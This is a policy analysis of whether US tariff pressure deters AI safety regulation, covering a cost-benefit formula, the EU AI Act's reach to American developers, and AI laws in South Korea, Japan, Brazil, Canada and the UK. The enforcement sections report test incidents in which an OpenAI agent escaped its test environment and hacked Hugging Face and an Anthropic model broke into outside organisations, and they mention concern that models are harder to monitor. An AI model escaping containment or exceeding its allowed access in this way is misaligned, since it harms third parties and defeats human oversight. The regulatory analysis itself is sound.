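In the simplest model, a government gives up a rule when the probability of retaliation, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the rule's value at home. Canada and India show why this needs a correction. Both gave way and then faced higher tariffs anyway, for other reasons. What matters is how much keeping the rule *adds* to the probability of a tariff:

(p₁ − p₀) × C > V

Here p₁ is the probability of the tariff if the government keeps the rule, p₀ is the probability if it gives way, C is the tariff's cost to the country, and V is the rule's value. If Washington is likely to impose the tariff whatever the government does, p₁ and p₀ are close together and the government has little reason to give way.

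Take Brazil's digital markets bill and a tariff rise of ten percentage points, with cost and value measured per year. All the inputs for the cost are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic:

1. Brazil exports $40 billion of goods a year to the United States.
2. Exemptions protect 40% of this, which leaves $24 billion exposed.
3. Each point of tariff reduces sales by 1.5%, so ten points reduce them by 15%, or $3.6 billion.
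4. Brazil recovers two thirds of the loss by selling elsewhere or producing other things. The remaining cost is $1.2 billion.

For the value, Brazil's Finance Ministry estimates that the bill could save Brazilian companies up to R$50.6 billion a year, or about $9.1 billion, according to The Rio Times. This is an upper bound from the ministry whose staff drafted the bill, and some of the savings would come at the expense of platforms based in Brazil. Suppose the real value is only a tenth of the estimate, about $0.91 billion. The break-even point is then:

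p₁ − p₀ = 0.91 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 76%

So Brazil should give up the bill only if keeping it made the tariff at least 76 percentage points more likely. If the ministry's full estimate were right, Brazil should keep the bill even if doing so made the tariff certain. But the result is sensitive to the fourth assumption. If exporters recovered none of their lost sales, the cost would be $3.6 billion and the break-even point would fall to about 25 percentage points.

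The sum also gives equal weight to a dollar lost by an exporter and a dollar saved by a shopkeeper, which politics rarely does. The proposed aircraft duty would hurt one well-known company, Embraer, while the bill's savings would be spread over thousands of firms that may not notice them. But the model also leaves out a drawback of yielding. Giardini observes that Washington has kept expanding its demands, including on governments that had already reached deals, so a concession on one rule may invite pressure on the next.

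### The same calculation for an AI safety rule

For an AI safety rule, V is the reduction in the yearly probability of a disaster, multiplied by the damage that the disaster would do to the country:

V = r × H

Suppose that Brazil required frontier developers to test their models, and that an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would cost the country $200 billion. Suppose also that the test made the same ten-point tariff 50 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of keeping the rule would be half of $1.2 billion, or $0.6 billion a year. To be worth that much, the test would have to reduce the yearly risk by:

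r = 0.6 ÷ 200 = 0.3 percentage points

If the risk started at 1% a year, the Brazilian rule would have to remove 30% of it. That is a lot to expect from one rule, especially if its test mostly repeats those that developers already run for the EU or at home.

However, a 50-point increase is probably too pessimistic for AI, since the US is not known to have imposed a penalty over an AI safety rule so far. If the test made the tariff only 5 points more likely, the test would need to remove just 3% of the risk. For AI safety rules, a government's estimate of how much the rule raises the chance of a tariff (p₁ − p₀) may therefore matter more than the tariff's size. Washington could raise that estimate with a vague threat while giving up almost nothing.

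Two features of safety rules make governments more likely to yield than the formula implies. The first is that most of the benefit goes to other countries. If a Brazilian test led a developer to fix a dangerous model everywhere, over 97% of the people protected would live outside Brazil, but Brazilian exporters would pay the whole tariff. A government that counts only benefits at home will therefore give up some rules that are well worth keeping for the world. This is one argument for countries to share the cost of retaliation.

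The second is that nobody can estimate r with much confidence. Machado could tell Congress that his bill might save Brazilians R$50 billion, a figure iG (2026) quoted before the vote. A minister defending a safety test has no comparable number, while exporters can calculate their tariff bill precisely. If the test works, voters will see no disaster and may conclude that the country never needed it. A serious AI accident would change this quickly by showing voters what the test is meant to prevent.

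## How EU law reaches American AI developers

The calculation for Brazil was based on the assumption that a safety test in one country can make a model safer everywhere. The EU is the best place to check this, because it already has binding duties for frontier developers and a market they would be reluctant to leave. If the assumption is right, the promises Washington obtained from Malaysia or Argentina matter less for safety, since people there would still use models that had gone through European tests.

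### Which developers and models the Act covers

Developers based outside the EU must follow the AI Act for any model they offer there. Most must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps their documentation and deals with the regulator.

Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

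The threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, is a hundred times higher, and crossing it creates only a presumption that a model poses such risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it is unusually capable, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the rules by training with slightly less computing power.

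Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, lists four further duties for developers of models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) identifies the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two are close to the arguments over online speech, so Washington would find rules on them easier to attack than a test for biological weapons.

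### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice turns them into instructions. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to do the following:

- Write a safety framework that sets out how much systemic risk they accept.
- Test each model and send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on it around the time of its European release.
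- Bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.
- Protect the model's weights against theft, including by their own staff.
- Report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, e.g. two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

A developer that has met the EU's requirements can release a model without prior approval from the AI Office. This makes the EU system less intrusive than the licensing of medicines or aircraft.

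Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since a company that refuses can expect more checks, but Meta refused and stayed in the European market.

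The Commission now lists 21 full signatories, and the best-known Chinese developers are not among them. Meta has since joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, so it does not object to every voluntary EU code.

### Bradford's five conditions

Market forces spread a jurisdiction's rules only under certain conditions. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five and argues that only the EU meets them all. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full analysis of how these conditions apply to AI. In their analysis, the spread of EU rules depends on whether a company chooses to stay in the EU market and, if so, whether it chooses to sell the EU version of its product elsewhere too.

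They were writing about the Commission's original draft, which had no specific duties for "foundation models", their term for what the Act now calls GPAI models. They thought such models might spread EU rules anyway, if developers found it hard to comply without fundamental changes to the model. The five conditions look like this for the frontier duties that the EU later added:

1. *A large market.* Siegmann and Anderljung separate absolute size, which keeps companies in the EU, from relative size, which makes them sell the EU version elsewhere. The EU has about 450 million people, and Nagrath reports that more than 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models. That is a lot of business to abandon. But most of the developers' customers are outside Europe, so the second kind of influence is weaker.
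2. *Regulatory capacity.* The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a secure channel for whistleblowers. It still depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.
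3. *Strict rules.* EU rules can only change conduct abroad where they demand more than other countries do. The United States has no equivalent federal law, though some states have similar duties. Bradford also stresses the political will to be strict. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, writing for the think tank CEPA while the EU was considering a delay to parts of the AI Act, saw a "Washington Pull" towards lighter rules. The EU did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, but it began enforcing the GPAI duties on schedule.
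4. *Targets that cannot move away.* Bradford contrasts capital, which can leave when rules become burdensome, with consumers, who mostly stay where they are. Because the AI Act follows the user, OpenAI would gain nothing by moving its offices or data centres. It could, however, withhold a model from Europe, and developers have sometimes done this.
5. *Products that cannot be split by region.* Bradford thinks this condition explains the most. A product can be indivisible for legal, technical or economic reasons, and frontier models are only partly so.

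### What a developer can split by region

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces one set of weights that serves every country. Making a separate version of a product can require changes early in its development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". For a frontier model, that could mean a second training run, which no developer would pay for just to avoid a European safety duty. After training, however, developers add much of what users see, including filters, labels and age checks, and they can vary these and the release date by country.

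A company that has decided to stay in Europe will sell the EU version everywhere if

D > L

where D is the cost of making and maintaining a second version, and L is what the company would lose outside Europe by selling the EU version there. Take a safeguard against help with biological weapons that the developer trains into the model. A second version without it would need its own tests and updates, so D is fairly large, while few paying customers would miss the help, so L is small. A limit on legal but offensive speech is the reverse. A filter for European users is cheap, and applying it to Americans would anger customers and probably the White House.

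Testing is an even clearer case, because the findings apply wherever the model is used. If a developer finds during its European risk assessment that its model can plan a cyberattack, it knows the same is true of the model Americans and Brazilians use. It could fix the problem only for Europeans, but it would then have to explain to a court or a journalist why it left everyone else exposed. This is roughly Bradford's point that some firms cannot risk showing some consumers that they matter less than Europeans.

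Developers can, however, limit the delay that testing causes to Europe. If a test takes three weeks and a model brings in $100 million a week, a fifth of it from Europe, delaying the launch everywhere postpones $300 million of revenue, while delaying it only in Europe postpones $60 million. The developer therefore has an incentive to launch in the United States first, which avoids postponing $240 million. Americans would still benefit from whatever the test found, but for three weeks they would be using a model that had not passed it.

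| EU duty | Can the developer limit it to Europe? | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Not really, since anyone can read it | Yes |
| Tests and risk assessment | No, they concern the shared weights | Yes, but possibly after release elsewhere |
| Safeguards trained into the model | Only by maintaining a second version | Usually |
| Filters and account checks | Yes, fairly cheaply | Only if customers elsewhere want them or don't mind |
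| Security of the weights | No, because a theft anywhere exposes the whole model | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Hardly, because the training data is shared | Mostly |
| Incident reports to the AI Office | Yes, and they are normally confidential | Only if the developer fixes the cause everywhere |
| Access for EU evaluators | Yes | Only through what they find |
| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | No |

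This partly matches what Siegmann and Anderljung expected of the rules for high-risk systems. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity would spread readily beyond the EU, but bans and simple notices would not.

Models with openly downloadable weights are an exception. Even if a developer refuses to license such a model in the EU, the model still poses a risk there, because Europeans can obtain a copy, and so can someone abroad who wants to attack a European hospital.

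### Have developers changed what they do outside Europe?

Good evidence of a de facto effect would be a practice that a developer adopted after the EU rule, applied outside Europe and had no other strong reason to adopt. Most published safety frameworks do not meet all three conditions. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Code existed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed in February 2025, in time for a deadline they had accepted at an AI summit in Seoul. The Code itself borrowed from these frameworks.

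The case of xAI is more suggestive of EU influence, though not conclusive. The company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, which drew public criticism from researchers at rival companies. On 20 August, less than three weeks after the EU duties began to apply, it published a report on the model and a finished version of its framework. But the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, so xAI did not yet have any EU duties for Grok 4. The criticism at home may explain the timing just as well.

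Incident reporting offers better evidence of EU law's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both had informed the Commission before going public, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. He spoke two days before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. But the two developers might have disclosed the break-ins even without the rules, because the victims could have done so first.

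Counter-evidence comes from products that reached Europe late or not at all. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to the EU only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld image-capable Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI brought its Sora video generator to the EU more than two months after its American launch in December 2024. All this happened before the GPAI duties applied, and privacy law was the main obstacle in at least the first case. These episodes show that a developer will treat Europe separately when the only difference is the launch date, but not that safety testing drives developers away.

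The de facto effect on frontier safety is therefore probably real but modest. Its most useful part may be that it keeps American developers from dropping safety practices they already have, which may also be the hardest part to observe because nothing visibly changes. Before August 2025, a developer could stop assessing its models for severe risks whenever competition made that inconvenient. If it did so now and kept selling in Europe, it would be breaking the law.

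Meta must obey the Act but has not signed the Code, so comparing it with OpenAI and Google, which have signed, can show what the Code adds. If Meta's public risk reports remain as thorough as theirs, the Code probably makes little difference outside Europe. If Meta's reports become much thinner, the signatories' promises are having some effect. US state laws complicate the comparison because they cover all three companies.

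### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", the private talks it has held with developers since 2025, as its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

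Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office took the first formal step on 29 August, when it sent two sets of information requests. The larger set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the private talks. These requests concerned transparency and copyright, so the number of companies is a poor measure of safety enforcement. The other set covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

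A developer must answer such a request and can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

In October Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of the safety requests of 29 August, so these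 may be the same letters.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, writes that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to end the inquiry politely.

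The open letter to EU leaders calls for the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had done no more than ask questions by then.

### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes from a test?

The two companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest whether the Act covers the incidents at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing. But he thinks the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he says happened with Hugging Face.

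The official's reading is sensible as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same harm whether or not the attacker was a finished product, but its legal basis is weaker. The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to someone, and an agent that escapes has not been supplied to anyone. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which slightly helps the Commission's case, but the drafters were thinking of planned trials rather than accidents.

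The Commission has a stronger argument if the developer already sells the model in Europe, because the exclusion for pre-market testing would no longer apply. The developer would have to treat the incident as information about a product on the market. Signatories of the Code have also promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

This dispute matters beyond the two cases because developers use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before selling them, and the July incidents show that a model can do damage outside the company during that time. If the companies' interpretation prevails, EU law will apply to a dangerous model only once its developer wants European customers. A developer that kept such a model for its own research would have almost no obligations to the EU for it.

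### Has American pressure slowed enforcement?

The timetable gives little sign that US pressure delayed enforcement. EU lawmakers wrote the one-year gap between the obligations and the fines into the AI Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The Commission sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining the power to make them, barely a month after Trump had threatened the EU with a Section 301 case over the Google fine.

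The Commission has also continued to act against American technology companies in general. In January 2026 it opened a DSA investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It also ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). On 3 December it announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, 2026). But these are platform and competition cases with identifiable European victims or rival firms. Officials willing to defend scam victims against Washington might still hesitate to act over a missing risk assessment.

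The lack of an AI Act fine so far doesn't show whether American pressure has slowed enforcement. In its DSA case against X, the Commission imposed a €120 million fine in December 2025, almost 26 months after its first information request in October 2023. At that pace, an AI Act case that began in August 2026 would end in October 2028. The comparison is imperfect because American pressure may have slowed the X case too.

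The preference for private talks is harder to interpret. A new regulator with a technically difficult job would sensibly start that way, and so would one that was afraid of tariffs. Better evidence of a chilling effect would be:

- officials or documents showing that the AI Office had a case ready and that the Commission's leadership held it back for trade reasons, as it reportedly did with several fines in 2025;
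- formal action against Mistral or a Chinese developer for conduct that the AI Office tolerated from an American one;
- a decision that the Commission postponed just before a tariff deadline, such as the hearing on 25 January 2027, and issued soon after it;
- a fine far below those for comparable breaches of other EU laws, without a legal explanation.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a fairly good test because the harm was public and both companies admitted it. If the AI Office closes the file without an evaluation, it should be able to explain why the companies' answers satisfied it. A ruling that the Act does not cover unreleased models would be a legal reason to stop, unrelated to tariffs.

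## Whether other countries still pass AI laws

The EU can enforce its rules on frontier developers even if no other country copies them, but Washington can isolate one regulator more easily than several. Many other governments are still legislating on AI, though very little of what they have passed binds the companies that build the models.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, France, Germany, Japan, the UK, Kenya and Peru. None hosts a developer known to have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below it. The team also chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages it could read, so the sample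 is not representative of the world.

In June and July 2026 the researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills rather than summaries. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, who has the duty, and whether the provision is law. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that too. An AI model proposed many of the entries, and the researchers checked each one against the original text.

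They found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Very few of the 85 apply to a developer:

- *Risk assessment:* only the EU and South Korea impose a general, binding duty on developers.
- *Evaluation:* six of 136 provisions are binding, and two of those reach the company that built the model, again in the EU and South Korea. (The paper's abstract contradicts this and says that only the EU has such a duty.)
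- *Incident reporting:* only the EU requires developers to report serious incidents.

Governments still passed AI rules in 2026. Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law in April, India changed its rules for online intermediaries in February, and Brazil's electoral court regulated synthetic campaign material. But these measures apply to offenders, platforms and distributors, whom authorities could already act against under older laws.

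The EU leads in these figures partly because the researchers took many of their categories from the AI Act. The mapping also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether governments have retreated since Trump returned to office. It would not include a bill that a minister abandoned before publication.

It is more informative about the de jure Brussels effect. Outside South Korea, governments that borrow from the AI Act have taken its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, but not its separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The high-risk rules are less relevant to frontier safety, and the EU itself has now postponed them.

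Schwab and colleagues also cite Christoph (2026), who argues that the EU has limited time to influence developers elsewhere. Most AI compliance consists of documents that a developer can choose to give only to Europeans. Safety rules for frontier models could require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those changes early enough. Meanwhile, firms build compliance systems around their own reading of vague rules, and those systems become expensive to change. Iradukunda (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that the Code of Practice already applies to the model itself and so becomes a global baseline for the companies that signed it. Iradukunda seems right about testing, though Christoph seems right that developers can limit the paperwork to Europe.

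### South Korea's law has a threshold and tiny fines

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It is the only non-EU law in the sample that bases developers' duties on a property of the model. According to Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act*, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a system for monitoring risks and responding to incidents. The developer does not have to report serious incidents to the government.

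South Korea's Act has much in common with the EU's, including a compute threshold, extra duties for sensitive uses and labels for AI-generated content. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that California uses and President Biden used in a 2023 order. This is ten times the EU's figure, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face extra duties tied to compute in the EU but not in South Korea.

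The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that in January the government believed no model in the world met all the criteria. The computing threshold probably does not explain this, since the research group Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Either the other two conditions exclude many models, or the ministry lacked the data to judge. By the summer the ministry was consulting on a notice for developers above the threshold, so some models may yet meet the criteria.

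The penalties are very light. The government promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions, and may extend it depending on international standards and the market. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a breach, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A foreign company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a local representative, and the maximum fine would be 0.003% of its revenue.

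South Korean companies had their own reasons to want leniency. In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) cites a survey by the country's Startup Alliance that found 98% of 101 AI start-ups had no system for complying. The alliance's co-head asked why South Korea had to be first. There is no known American demand for the grace period or the low fines.

Washington could have complained about South Korea's representative rule. Officials concede that it will probably apply only to a handful of global companies, such as Google and OpenAI (Cho, 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). That resembles the discrimination "in fact" that USTR found in France's digital tax, but the US has not visibly punished South Korea for it.

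More recent criticism in South Korea is that the law does too little. A lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) said in November that the law leaves unclear which companies bear which duties and lacks procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

### Japan relies on guidance

Japan passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that takes almost nothing from the EU's approach. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but the law contains no fines, compute threshold or mandatory tests.

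American pressure probably doesn't explain the bill's light approach. The cabinet approved the bill in February 2025, before Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, and an expert panel had already recommended that approach.

Japanese guidance can also be stronger than it looks. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchasing requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update, but it affects only developers that want to sell to the government, directly or through a supplier.

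### Brazil's stalled AI bill

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338, a general AI law, in December 2024. The bill bans uses with "excessive" risk, such as autonomous weapons without human control, and puts extra duties on high-risk uses, including health care, credit and recruitment, according to Exame's *Marco legal para uso da inteligência artificial segue em tramitação* (2025). This structure closely resembles the AI Act's. The bill also requires developers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents, though sectoral authorities set the reporting deadline.

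Brazil's AI bill is more demanding on copyright than the EU's AI Act. Developers would have to pay for protected works used in training, and rights holders could refuse to let their works be used. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), the bill was still waiting on 5 November 2026 for the opinion of its rapporteur in the lower house, who had held that role since May 2025. About 40 related bills are attached to it. Any change would send it back to the Senate, and most of its provisions would take effect two years after publication.

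One of the competing proposals, Bill 762/2026, concentrates on sectors where an AI error could endanger lives, rights or essential services (Diniz and Redondo, *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*, 2026). Infobae's *Diputados de Brasil aprobaron una iniciativa antimonopolio contra las grandes empresas tecnológicas* (2026) suggests that the bill's prospects may improve in February, when a more conservative Congress takes office. Brazil would have some power to enforce a strict law because it is the third-largest user of ChatGPT, after the United States and India, according to OpenAI.

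American officials have focused on Brazil's digital markets bill rather than its AI bill. The Rio Times' *Brazil May Vote on Big Tech Rules Next Week* (2026) reports that 20 Republican members of Congress asked Greer in July to raise the digital markets bill in trade talks, and that US Embassy representatives met its rapporteur. The lower house passed it in December anyway. No American official is known to have attacked the AI bill in this way, yet it hasn't left committee. Copyright and competing bills therefore seem to explain its delay better than fear of Washington does.

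### Canada after its AI and Data Act

Canada's proposed AI and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the government had offered amendments to cover general-purpose ones. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. Trump had not yet taken office, and the bill was already stuck in committee.

The decision not to revive it is harder to explain. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in June 2025 that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints on AI. He was describing an obstacle to regulation, not a threat against Canada. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said the country lacked a general law because the government prioritised commercialisation. The AI strategy of June 2026 proposed no new regulatory measures for AI use, according to experts quoted in BetaKit's *Canada's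 AI strategy promises to protect citizens*.

Ottawa did introduce two narrower bills that month. Bill C-34 would require companies behind AI chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have a protocol for users in crisis. Bill C-36, on privacy, would require organisations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people. It would allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

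Neither bill requires a frontier developer to test a model for severe risks. But Canada, which had given up its digital services tax a year earlier, now proposes fines on the worldwide revenue of American companies. This suggests that a government can concede one measure and still regulate.

### The UK's missing bill

In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. This would have been one of the few binding laws on frontier AI, and the EU had little influence on it.

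The UK government postponed AI regulation to align with the Trump administration's policy and avoid discouraging investment in AI, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* (June 2025). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that in the next session he would introduce a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright. By March 2026 the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation it had announced, according to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). In September there was still no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

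Britain's delay is the best candidate for a chilling effect on an AI safety rule, but an imperfect one. Ministers may have feared retaliation, or hoped that a lighter regime would encourage American companies to build data centres in Britain. Either motive would look like "alignment" from outside. The copyright dispute gave them another reason to wait, because musicians and authors objected to the government's plans and had allies in the House of Lords.

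Without a law, the Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a change if it finds a danger.

### The EU's own retreat

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

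The duties on GPAI models survived almost unchanged, including the compute threshold, the tests for models with systemic risk and the start of enforcement on 2 August. In a smaller change that affects frontier developers, the Commission lost its power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU, so it can no longer use that power to apply the safety chapter to companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta. But some providers must now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

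There are four main explanations for the delay:

1. *Missing standards.* Companies were supposed to follow technical standards that spell out the high-risk duties, but the European standards bodies were late. This was the Commission's own reason, and it fits what the Omnibus postponed. Developers of GPAI models already had the Code of Practice.
2. *Competitiveness.* Mario Draghi's report for the Commission blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. It appeared in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election.
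3. *Industry lobbying.* In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it for GPAI models too, and did not get that part.
4. *American pressure.* The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that, according to a senior EU official, Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Omnibus that month, five days before Lutnick's visit.

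The official's remark shows that the two sides discussed the Act, but not that the talks changed it. If Washington had dictated the Omnibus, it would probably have included more relief for frontier developers, because the US Mission had attacked the Code in its April 2025 letter. However, American trade associations care a good deal about the high-risk rules, so the delay helped American companies too. Most likely, the EU would have postponed these duties anyway, because enforcing them without standards would have been awkward, and American pressure probably made the decision slightly easier.

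### Rating the evidence of American pressure

In the ratings below, "direct" means a document or an official involved shows that American pressure changed the measure. "Circumstantial" means the government had a reported reason to consider the US position, but nobody has shown that this was decisive. "Absent" means the two are linked at most by timing.

| Delay or weakness | Known American role | Domestic causes | Evidence of an effect |
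|---|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk duties | Talks about changing the AI Act | Late standards, lobbying, competitiveness | Circumstantial |
| UK postpones its frontier bill | No known demand, but a reported wish to align | Investment, copyright | Circumstantial, fairly strong |
| Canada's AI and Data Act dies | None known | Suspension of Parliament | Absent |
| Canada does not replace it | The minister cites American reluctance to regulate | Priority on commercialisation | Circumstantial, weak |
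| South Korea's grace period and low fines | None known | Unprepared start-ups, industrial policy | Absent |
| Japan avoids binding duties | None known | Preference for guidance | Absent |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 stalls | Pressure on a different bill | Copyright, competing bills | Absent |
| Chile's AI bill stalls | None known | Opposition at hearings, a new government | Absent |

In Chile, the government's revised bill closely followed the EU AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, according to two experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues.

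None of the eight cases has direct evidence. The American letter against the EU's Code of Practice failed. Vietnam is another counterexample, because it passed a general, risk-based AI law in December 2025 while negotiating with Washington over tariffs.

However, a simple count understates the importance of the British bill. Most of the other measures were general AI laws in which duties on frontier developers were a minor part or absent. The British bill was mainly about frontier models, and the evidence of American influence is strongest there. Governments have little reason to admit that they gave in to American pressure, so direct evidence might take years to emerge even if the effect is real.

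### Where incidents and public demand moved legislation forward

The EU's Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but strengthened another part of the Act. Months after the Commission began investigating sexualised images made with Grok, the Omnibus banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images made without consent, both from 2 December 2026. The US government could hardly object to the aim, because Trump had signed a law against non-consensual intimate images in May 2025.

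Canada's chatbot duties respond to a similar demand. In June 2026, the month the government introduced Bill C-34, Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of her daughter Alice. Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* reports her claim that ChatGPT first told Alice to seek help but later reinforced harmful views. No court has tested the allegations. Carrier wants independent safety audits, which would go further than the duties reported for the bill. The new regulator would take about 18 months to set up.

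In Britain, break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models revived debate about severe risks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. The ban would cover any AI system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government does not back the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. Parliament's human rights committee separately called for a general AI bill.

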